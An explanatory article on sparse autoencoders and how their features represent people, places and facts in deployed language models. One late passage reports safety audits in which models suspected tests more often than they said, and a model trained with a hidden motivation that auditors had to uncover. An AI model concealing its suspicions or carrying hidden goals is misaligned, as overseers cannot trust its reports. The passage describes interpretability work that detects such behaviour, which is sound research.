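# Sparse autoencoder features for people, places and facts in large deployed language models

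## Facts, activations and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts that people can name. When trained on a large language model, it learns thousands or millions of units, each of which responds to some kind of text, such as a bug in computer code or a discussion of neuroscience. Some respond to a single landmark, city or person. The best-known case is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They found a unit in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, whose strongest responses were essentially all to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the unit to a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

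A model that can mention a landmark can usually also give its location, and something in the model's internal activity must lead from the landmark to the location. Finding a unit that responds to the Eiffel Tower does not show whether that unit helps produce the answer "France".

### Facts as triples

Researchers who study factual knowledge in language models write a fact as an entity, a relation and an attribute, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, France). The labels vary between papers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls the entity the "subject", and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) calls the attribute the "object".

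Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" correctly if "France" is the most probable continuation. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) counts a fact as stored when the model predicts the attribute from a prompt that gives the entity and the relation. One prompt is weak evidence, since a model might continue a familiar sentence from word statistics alone. According to *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), evaluators therefore usually try several wordings of the same entity and relation.

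Facts don't always fit this scheme neatly. A person has one date of birth but may have several siblings or occupations, so some relations have no single right answer. "Paris" would also be a true ending for the Eiffel Tower sentence. The direction in which a fact is stated matters too. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) reports that changing the model's answer to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" did not carry over to the reversed sentence that starts from Seattle, and that altering both took two edits.

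### From tokens to a prediction

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two older models that Geva and colleagues examined, each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An attribute may take several tokens, so a model that correctly predicts "Washington" may first predict just "Wash".

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of a later one. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to bring it back down to the original size. Each number the nonlinear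 function produces is the activation of one neuron.

Neither part overwrites the vector it reads. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, the update is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that the layers so far have added, and the layers communicate only through it.

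After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final token, "in", but the landmark's name appears several tokens earlier. Attention therefore has to move information from the earlier tokens to the final one. Geva and colleagues found that, in the two models they studied, information about the relation reached the final token before information about the entity did.

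### Why single neurons are hard to read

Searching a model for a neuron that fires on the Eiffel Tower mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The residual stream doesn't even have a natural set of neurons to inspect, because one could rotate its axes, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly the same.

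Researchers instead look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation vector, and an activation can contain more or less of it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions. If concepts 1 and 2 are present with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, the activation is roughly $a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their directions. The classic example is word vector arithmetic, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives approximately "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also gave a reason to expect linear representations, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step but could not do this for a concept stored in a nonlinear code.

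The hypothesis has held up as an approximation, in that many concepts follow a direction well enough over a useful range. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) rates the strong version, in which every concept has a universal and disentangled direction, as almost certainly false for transformers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. Research surveyed in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) formally links the directions used to read a concept to those used to change the output, which in principle need not be the same.

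A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, and the residual stream has to carry much more than that. *A Mathematical Framework* calculates that an MLP typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit more into the stream by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of these directions grows exponentially with $d$. Because they overlap slightly, a concept that is present also produces a faint false signal along the directions of other concepts, which is called interference. If each concept is rare, few of these false signals coincide, and a nonlinear function can remove the small ones.

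The 2022 paper shows this in a tiny network that compresses five input properties into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. When the properties were almost always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four as two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that rare concepts are the natural candidates for superposition. Landmarks and people fit this description, since few texts mention the Eiffel Tower, for example.

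Only a limited number of concepts can be present at once. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, study a simplified case in which each of $n$ concepts is either on or off. They prove that a readout with one linear step and one nonlinear step identifies which concepts are on with high probability if the directions are well spread and the expected number on is at most of order $d/\log n$. If an adversary chooses which concepts are on, their guarantee covers only about $\sqrt{d}$ of them.

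Superposition is probably not the only cause of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers loss, so it favours the mixed neuron even without superposition. After this argument and some failed attempts to train models without mixed neurons, the group instead decomposed the activations of a model that was already trained.

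### The sparse autoencoder

*Towards Monosemanticity* introduced the method in its present form, though Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues independently developed a similar approach that year. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They trained autoencoders on these vectors with between 512 and 131,072 learned units, focusing on a run with 4,096. The learned units are called features, and the full set is called the dictionary. Most features were far easier to interpret than neurons, including features for Arabic script and for DNA sequences. However, a one-layer model stores only shallow information about the world, and many of the features represented patterns such as "a biology noun is likely after this *the*".

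The version that Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet takes an activation $x$ from the residual stream. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned list of weights, $b_i$ a learned offset (the bias), and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

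$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of the weights to minimise the average, over many activations, of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty that grows with feature activity, which drives most features to zero on any given token. Without it, the autoencoder could copy its input and separate nothing. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and a higher value gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ is the length of the decoder vector. Without it, the autoencoder could halve every $f_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. With the factor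 included, Templeton and colleagues define a feature's direction as $d_i$ scaled to length one, and its activation as $f_i(x)$ times the length of $d_i$.

Training produces features without names, and researchers name them afterwards based on the texts that activate them. Neither step uses a list of landmarks.

### A worked example

In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Ivanitskiy and colleagues use these vectors for red, green and blue. Here they represent the Eiffel Tower, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Space Needle. The encoder weights equal the directions, each encoder bias is −0.1, the decoder bias is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

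When a text mentions only the Eiffel Tower, the activation is (1, 0). Multiplying it by the three sets of encoder weights gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The biases lower these to 0.9, −0.6 and −0.6, and the ReLU leaves 0.9, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the loss is 0.19.

Feature activations of 1, 0 and 0 would have rebuilt the vector perfectly, but with a higher loss of 0.20, so training settles on the understated value. This bias is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their autoencoders. Later designs address it directly. Gated autoencoders compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active, and TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

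The activations 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 also rebuild (1, 0) exactly, because the three directions cancel when they occur in equal amounts. The same vector could therefore mean "Eiffel Tower" or "all three landmarks, the Eiffel Tower most of all". The penalty for the second reading is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.50, which is higher than for the first and so rules it out. Using this penalty assumes that texts rarely mention all the landmarks at once. If a text mentioned all three equally, the activation would be (0, 0), the same as for a text that mentions none.

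When the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder outputs 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The right two features are active, but at less than half their true strength, and the squared error rises to 0.36. The directions interfere with each other because any two of them have a dot product of −0.5. In a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions, the best arrangements of a much larger number of directions reduce the dot products to about 0.01 in size, and the interference shrinks accordingly.

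A more sophisticated algorithm could recover the exact strengths in the toy case. Bricken and colleagues had tried several but preferred the simple encoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples and partly because they worried that a stronger method might extract information from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

### Three meanings of "feature"

In the literature, "feature" can mean a property of the world or of a text (such as being about the Eiffel Tower), a direction that the model uses in its computation, or a learned unit in a dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses two of these senses within about a page, first for the concepts that a network represents as directions and then for the units of the autoencoder's hidden layer. In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions and did not firmly commit to any. It is least confusing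 to use "feature" for the learned unit and "concept" for whatever it responds to.

The distinction matters because things in the world, directions in the model and units in the dictionary don't always correspond. A model may have no separate direction for a real but obscure chapel, or it may have one that the dictionary missed, in which case the direction is left in the reconstruction error. A dictionary may also contain a unit that tracks a concept well but corresponds to nothing the model uses. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description, though they found similar features in different models. Features are clearly not just individual neurons, at least. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled from their smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation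 above 0.3 with the feature.

How to interpret a finding about facts depends on which meaning of "feature" is used. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use "feature" for a direction that unites the many ways of referring to one entity, and describe a fact such as "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" as a learned connection between two such directions. A sparse autoencoder trained on a single point in the residual stream can supply candidates for the two directions, but it does not model the connection, which lies in the weights of later layers.

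## Dictionaries trained on deployed models

After Bricken and colleagues' work on a one-layer model, it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on the models people use, since they might become too expensive or large models might organise their activations differently. Templeton and colleagues tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which they describe as a production-scale model, meaning roughly one that a company offers to customers rather than one built for an experiment. The term has no fixed threshold, and Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size. The group used the version then in service, released in March 2024, which Anthropic had already fine-tuned to act as an assistant. OpenAI published a dictionary for GPT-4 about two weeks after the Sonnet paper. Later dictionaries cover large open-weight models, which anyone can download.

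### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues took their activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. They used the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, which reduces the compute needed. They chose the middle of the model because they expected it to contain abstract concepts, whereas the earliest layers are closer to the input text and the last layers are closer to the output.

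Their remaining reason was a problem they call cross-layer superposition. Training doesn't require a model to compute a concept in a single layer, so the model may build it up in small contributions from several layers. A dictionary trained on one layer's output would capture only a fragment. The residual stream adds up all the contributions so far, which should recombine the fragments. But if later layers supply part of a concept, a dictionary trained in the middle of the model will still capture an incomplete version.

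The dictionary's training text resembled part of Sonnet's original training data but contained no images and no conversations in the format Anthropic uses for its assistant. Many features still responded to images of the concepts they tracked in text, and one responded especially reliably to the assistant format. This is some evidence that the features reflect something in Sonnet and not just regularities in the dictionary's training text.

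The group trained three dictionaries. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which for the largest dictionary is less than one in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, which the group defined as never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Remaining features |
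|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The 34-million-feature dictionary therefore has about 12 million working features. It is eight times the size of the middle dictionary but has only about four times as many working features. A feature dies when its encoder output falls below zero on every input. The ReLU then always returns zero, so small changes to the feature's weights don't affect the loss and training does nothing to revive it.

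By this definition, a feature for a village church mentioned once in 100 million tokens would probably count as dead even if it worked perfectly. Most dead features are presumably failures of training, but the published percentages don't distinguish them from working features for rare entities.

Sonnet's dictionaries did contain features for better-known entities. Templeton and colleagues describe features in the smallest dictionary for Kobe Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles and California. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary.

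### Choosing the size with scaling laws

A larger dictionary can represent more concepts, but each feature needs enough training examples. If everything else stays fixed, training compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Training uses each piece of text only once, so more steps also require more data. With a fixed compute budget, the best choice lies between training a huge dictionary briefly and training a small one for a long time.

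Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with many combinations of size and training length and recorded which combination gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law with compute, so each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best number of features and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. With four times the compute, the best dictionary would therefore have more than twice as many features and train for less than twice as many steps. The group used this analysis to choose the number of steps for the largest dictionary. They extrapolated a similar trend to set the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.

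The scaling laws show how to allocate compute efficiently, but not how many features are enough. They predict training loss, which is only a proxy for how interpretable the features are. Dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but there is no independent list of Sonnet's concepts to check them against. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their dictionaries were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and Sonnet could name London boroughs for which even the largest dictionary had no feature. The researchers estimated that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet.

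### The GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They took these from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, late enough to contain many concepts but before the layers that specialise in predicting the next token. Each passage was only 64 tokens long, which they acknowledged might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

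They used a TopK autoencoder, which avoids shrinkage. They also reduced the share of dead features to 7%. In their tests on smaller models, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. Most of the reduction came from two changes. They initialized each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction, and they added a second loss term that trains the dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. This term gives dead features a gradient, which the ordinary loss does not.

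Gao and colleagues also measured how many tokens a dictionary needs before further training stops helping. For GPT-4, the number grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features, so a dictionary twice the size needs about 1.6 times as many tokens. They ran out of compute before the 16-million-feature dictionary reached that point. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

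For GPT-4, they fitted the error as a function of $n$ and the number of active features per token, $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

$L$ is the share of variance that the dictionary does not explain. The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the right-hand term doesn't depend on $n$. With 32 active features per token, the formula gives an unexplained share of about 36% for a million features and 30% for 16 million. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 20% unexplained. The formula is a fit that holds only when $k$ is small, so the 20% figure is an extrapolation well beyond any dictionary the group trained.

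The floor on reconstruction error surprised the researchers, because a large enough dictionary could in principle store every activation and reconstruct each one exactly. They suspect that activations mix more and less structured components, perhaps including pure noise. Missing the remainder does no harm if it is noise, but if it has structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture, adding more features won't recover it.

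To find out how much the error matters to GPT-4, Gao and colleagues replaced its activations with the reconstructions, let the later layers run as usual and measured how well the model predicted the next token. The altered GPT-4 predicted text as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities, since performance improves slowly with compute. The group preferred this measure to the one used in earlier studies, which compared the damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By that earlier measure, the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the model's performance, which makes the loss look much smaller. Setting the whole residual stream to zero wrecks the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

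The paper by Gao and colleagues does not describe any entity features. The example in OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) responds to phrases about things being flawed, and the paper mentions others for technical concepts such as algebraic rings. The group did look for the single feature that best predicted the answer to each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a person is alive and whether they are a politician, an athlete or a singer. Over the whole set of tasks, features predicted the answers better than individual dimensions of the residual stream did. The tasks about people concern attributes that many people share, and the group ran no comparable test for features of individual people. GPT-4 may well have such features, since a Sonnet dictionary one-sixteenth the size of GPT-4's had one for Kobe Bryant.

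### What reconstruction error implies

An activation is the sum of the dictionary's reconstruction and an error, and the model's later layers use both. For the Sonnet dictionaries, the error may account for up to 35% of the variance in the activations. An explanation of Sonnet's behaviour in terms of features alone therefore describes a degraded copy of the model.

The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that the first token of a text was unusually easy to reconstruct in the small model GPT-2, but in many layers, replacing its activation with the reconstruction harmed predictions more than doing so at other tokens. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch when they trained dictionaries on Google's Gemma 3. The share of unexplained variance was about the same for the residual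 stream as for attention and MLP outputs, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction consistently harmed predictions more.

Average loss is also a weak test of whether a dictionary captures facts about particular entities. Suppose one token in a million depends on knowing about a certain landmark. If the reconstruction dropped all of that information, the loss on those tokens might rise by several units, but the average loss would rise by only a few millionths of a unit. A dictionary could therefore score very well overall while missing information about most of the world's landmarks.

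Reconstruction error weakens some claims about features more than others. If a feature is active whenever a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, that remains true whatever else the dictionary misses. If changing the feature changes the model's answer, that is evidence that its direction matters, too. Claims that something is absent are much weaker. When no feature for France is active on the Eiffel Tower's name, the model may not have retrieved the country yet, or the country may be in the error. Any claim that a list of features fully explains an answer has the same problem.

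OpenAI estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. Nobody has trained a dictionary near this size on a deployed model, so for now any account of a fact in such a model includes reconstruction error, the part of the model's activations that the dictionary doesn't capture.

### Later dictionaries

McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. At each layer, they covered the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Researchers can therefore follow a concept through a model, which they could not do with a single dictionary in the middle of Sonnet. But the Gemma dictionaries are smaller. Most layers have versions with about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and only four layers per model have a residual-stream version with a million. Rare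 entities need large dictionaries, so researchers will probably find fewer entities with this suite, even though they can look in more places.

The group also adapted the dictionaries to the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training them further on conversations, including the models' own responses. This fills one of the gaps in the Sonnet training data. Their automated tests found that features that are active less often tend to be slightly easier to interpret, which is encouraging for entity features because most entities are rare. Their paper evaluates the dictionaries as a whole and reports no entity features, but others can download the weights and search for them.

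Google DeepMind (2025) presented the suite mainly as a tool for studying safety problems, such as jailbreaks and differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the company's interpretability team says it has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how much dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice.

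Goodfire, an interpretability company, has also trained dictionaries on two large open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's R1. Researchers at Anthropic moved on to transcoders and traced how features in one layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku affect features in later layers.

### Describing activations in words

A more recent method, described by Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaces the dictionary with two modified copies of the language model. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. The method keeps the basic structure of an autoencoder but passes the information through text instead of a list of active features.

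According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic used the method in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. The results suggested that the models suspected a test more often than they said they did. In a separate exercise, an automated auditor had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without access to the relevant training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

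These are tests of a model's suspicions and motives, and the announcement reports nothing comparable for entities or facts. The method has no fixed set of units, so it can't have entity features like those in a dictionary. A description might mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but there would be no feature activation to measure across millions of texts. Such surveys would also take a lot of computation, since the method writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

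Accuracy is a bigger problem for questions about facts. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as a quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. Even a true detail could mislead. If the description of an activation reads "the Eiffel Tower, in France", the activation may contain the country, or the copy that writes the description could have added it. Both that copy and the one that rebuilds the activation have learned where the Eiffel Tower is, so a good reconstruction doesn't show whether the activation contained the country.

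In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes extending the method to describe what happens between two layers instead of what an activation contains at one layer. This would address more directly how a model gets from a landmark to its country, but the work is at an early stage.

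## When a feature stands for an entity

To call something "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is to make a claim about when it is active. The claim fails if the feature is active on texts that have nothing to do with the bridge, and it is incomplete if the feature stays inactive on texts that mention it. Specificity is the probability that the entity is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is the probability that the feature is active when the entity is present. If an activation $f$ counts only when it exceeds a threshold $t$, and $E$ means that the text refers to the entity, then

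$$\text{specificity}(t) = P(E \mid f > t), \qquad \text{sensitivity}(t) = P(f > t \mid E)$$

Statisticians usually call the left-hand quantity precision and use "specificity" for something else, but the literature on features has settled on these names.

The threshold matters a lot for rare entities. Suppose one token in a million refers to a landmark, and a feature is active on 90% of those tokens and on one in 100,000 of the others. The false activations outnumber the true ones by about eleven to one, so specificity is only 8%. If a higher threshold cuts the false activations to one in 100 million tokens and keeps 80% of the true ones, specificity rises to 99%.

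An entity feature activates strongly almost only on references to one entity, so it needs high specificity only above a high activation threshold. It doesn't need high sensitivity, but if its sensitivity is low, an inactive feature is poor evidence that the entity is absent. Templeton and colleagues also wanted changes to a feature's activation to have a related effect on the model's output, and clamping the bridge feature had such an effect.

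### The rubric test

The earlier work on a one-layer model focused on features for easily recognised sets of tokens, such as Arabic script, where a program can check every token. Because no program can reliably detect whether a passage refers to a bridge, Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, to compare each feature's description with the text that activated it and score the match from 0 to 3.

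| Score | Relation between the description and the activating text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating text, or related to the passage near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

Opus scored how well text matched a feature's description, using roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features. The features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The researchers checked some of the scores by hand. Opus rated the text highly consistent with the description when a feature was strongly active, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. The bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The transit feature was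 weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular machine parts.

The group offered several explanations for the decline. The strength of an activation might represent Sonnet's confidence that the bridge is present, or the feature might respond most to the bridge and less to similar things. The dictionary might have separated the concepts imperfectly. Overlapping directions might interfere with each other inside Sonnet, or the description might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. The scores don't show which explanation is correct. The feature's weak activation on Alcatraz carries information about Alcatraz if the feature responds in proportion to similarity, but it is noise if the cause is interference.

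Templeton and colleagues picked the four features because they were easy to describe. To see whether features are generally easier to describe than neurons, they compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen MLP neurons. Opus wrote an explanation of each one from some of its activations, then used the explanation to predict others. The predictions were significantly better for the features. Random features also scored higher on the rubric than neurons from the preceding layer. The researchers then read a further sample of 50 features and 50 neurons themselves, and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. This is good evidence for looking at features instead of neurons, but a random feature can be easy to describe without having anything to do with an entity.

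### Other languages and images

Sensitivity is harder to test, because it requires a fair sample of texts that refer to the entity. Researchers who write these texts, or have a model write them, choose what counts as a typical reference. A feature may also respond to something narrower than its description, so a miss may mean only that the description is too broad. Templeton and colleagues found no rigorous method that would work at scale, so they did a spot check instead.

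"Scaling Monosemanticity" gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In every language, the bridge feature was strongly active and had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. The Russian name translates the words "golden gate", whereas the Greek text spells out the English sounds, so the feature can't be responding to a fixed string of letters.

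The check doesn't show how much of the activation came from the bridge's name, because it averages over the whole opening sentence of an encyclopedia article, which usually mentions San Francisco and the strait as well. That sentence is also about the clearest reference to the bridge that anyone could write, so the check doesn't show whether the feature would respond to a passing mention such as "that red bridge we drove over".

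The feature was also active on a photograph of the bridge. Some features respond to almost any image, so the researchers discarded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature ranked first, followed by features for places in San Francisco, the city's phone numbers, and descriptions of landmarks and nature trails. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, other entity features also respond to names, descriptions and images.

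Other features are also active when a text names the bridge. On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the bridge feature is the strongest of several. The next strongest responds to the word "bridge" in multiple languages. After it come a feature for phrases that involve "Golden Gate", one for the word "Bridge" inside the names of particular bridges, such as the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke", and one for the names of landmarks like Machu Picchu and Times Square. Sonnet's activation therefore also records that the token is a word for a bridge, that it belongs to a proper name and that the name is a landmark's. Setting the bridge feature to zero would leave all of this information in place.

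### People, countries and neighbouring places

Sonnet's dictionaries contain features for many famous people. These features are active on the people's names, on descriptions of them, and on relevant historical background. The country features also respond to descriptions of a country, but they are strongly active only on references to that country.

| Entity | Dictionary | Subjects of some strongly activating texts |
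|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 4 million | A biography, his thought experiments, his brain |
| Rosalind Franklin | 4 million | Her X-ray image, why she received no Nobel Prize |
| Amelia Earhart | 4 million | Her last flight, the search for her remains |
| Rwanda | 34 million | Mineral exports, the border with Tanzania, Paul Kagame |
| Iceland | 34 million | Equal pay, the election of a female president |
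| Belgium | 34 million | Waffles, its two main languages, 500 days without a government |

One of the texts for the Earhart feature mentions "her disappearance during her attempt to circumnavigate the globe in 1937" without naming her. This suggests that the feature responds to the person, although the published snippets are short and an earlier sentence could have named her. The same group includes features for Abraham Lincoln and Margaret Thatcher, and there is also a feature for Canada.

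Features with similar directions tend to have related subjects. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, close to the bridge feature. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye were further still. Anthropic also lists neighbours that are not places, including the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake, California governor Gavin Newsom and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. These close neighbours may explain some of the bridge feature's weak activations, since close directions interfere more.

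### Hard cases

The feature for popular tourist attractions in the smallest Sonnet dictionary is active on the Eiffel Tower, the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to a category, so it may be very sensitive to the Eiffel Tower but isn't specific to it. Someone who looked only at texts about the tower could easily take it for an Eiffel Tower feature. To catch this mistake, a researcher needs contrasting texts about other landmarks. Templeton and colleagues often searched for features this way, keeping those active on a set of related prompts and discarding those also active on a set of unrelated ones.

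A feature for California in the same dictionary is harder to classify. It is most active on the text that follows the word "California", such as a list of the state's natural disasters, and less active on the word itself. It counts as active when "the entity is present" only if that phrase means that the passage is about the state, rather than that the current token names it. The looser reading makes more sense for a model that has to keep track of what a passage is about. A search confined to the tokens of an entity's name can therefore miss or underrate a feature that represents the entity.

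The same feature is active on a prompt that refers to the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball without naming California. A rater who counted only explicit mentions would call this a false activation, although Sonnet has apparently inferred the right state. A feature's specificity rating for an entity therefore depends on whether the rater accepts implied references.

The name of the Los Angeles feature may be too broad. Its strongest examples include phone numbers with the city's area codes, web addresses at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a headline about traffic. Templeton and colleagues label it "Los Angeles" in one place and call it the area code feature in another. All of the examples relate to the city, so it is an entity feature by a loose standard, but it might not respond to text about the city's history or architecture.

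### The objection from weak activations

An early critic of the Sonnet paper argued that even its showcase feature has a misleading name, and compared calling it "Golden Gate Bridge" to calling water "the drowning liquid". Most of the feature's activations are weak, and by the paper's own rubric, the median text that activates it is irrelevant to the bridge. A name based on the strongest examples would then describe a small and unusual part of what the feature does.

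Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They replied that the strongest activations affect Sonnet's behaviour most and that very weak ones probably mean little. They added that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without increasing the reconstruction error much. The Gemma 3 dictionaries do this through their activation function, JumpReLU, which returns zero for anything below a learned threshold.

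The share of a feature's activity that comes from one entity depends on how one measures activity. Suppose a feature activates at strength 10 on 50 references to the bridge and at strength 0.5 on 950 other texts. The bridge accounts for 5% of the activations but 51% of their total strength. It also accounts for 95% of the sum of their squares, the relevant quantity for squared reconstruction error. A later set of evaluations in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, includes a score that weights each example by the feature's activation relative to its maximum, so weak activations count for less.

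The reply convincingly defends the name but doesn't show what the weak activations do. Later layers could add up many of them or combine them with other features. In that case, ablating the bridge feature would also disturb Sonnet's processing of texts that don't mention the bridge. The name is reliable for strong activations, but any study that treats every activation above zero as a reference to the bridge will be wrong most of the time.

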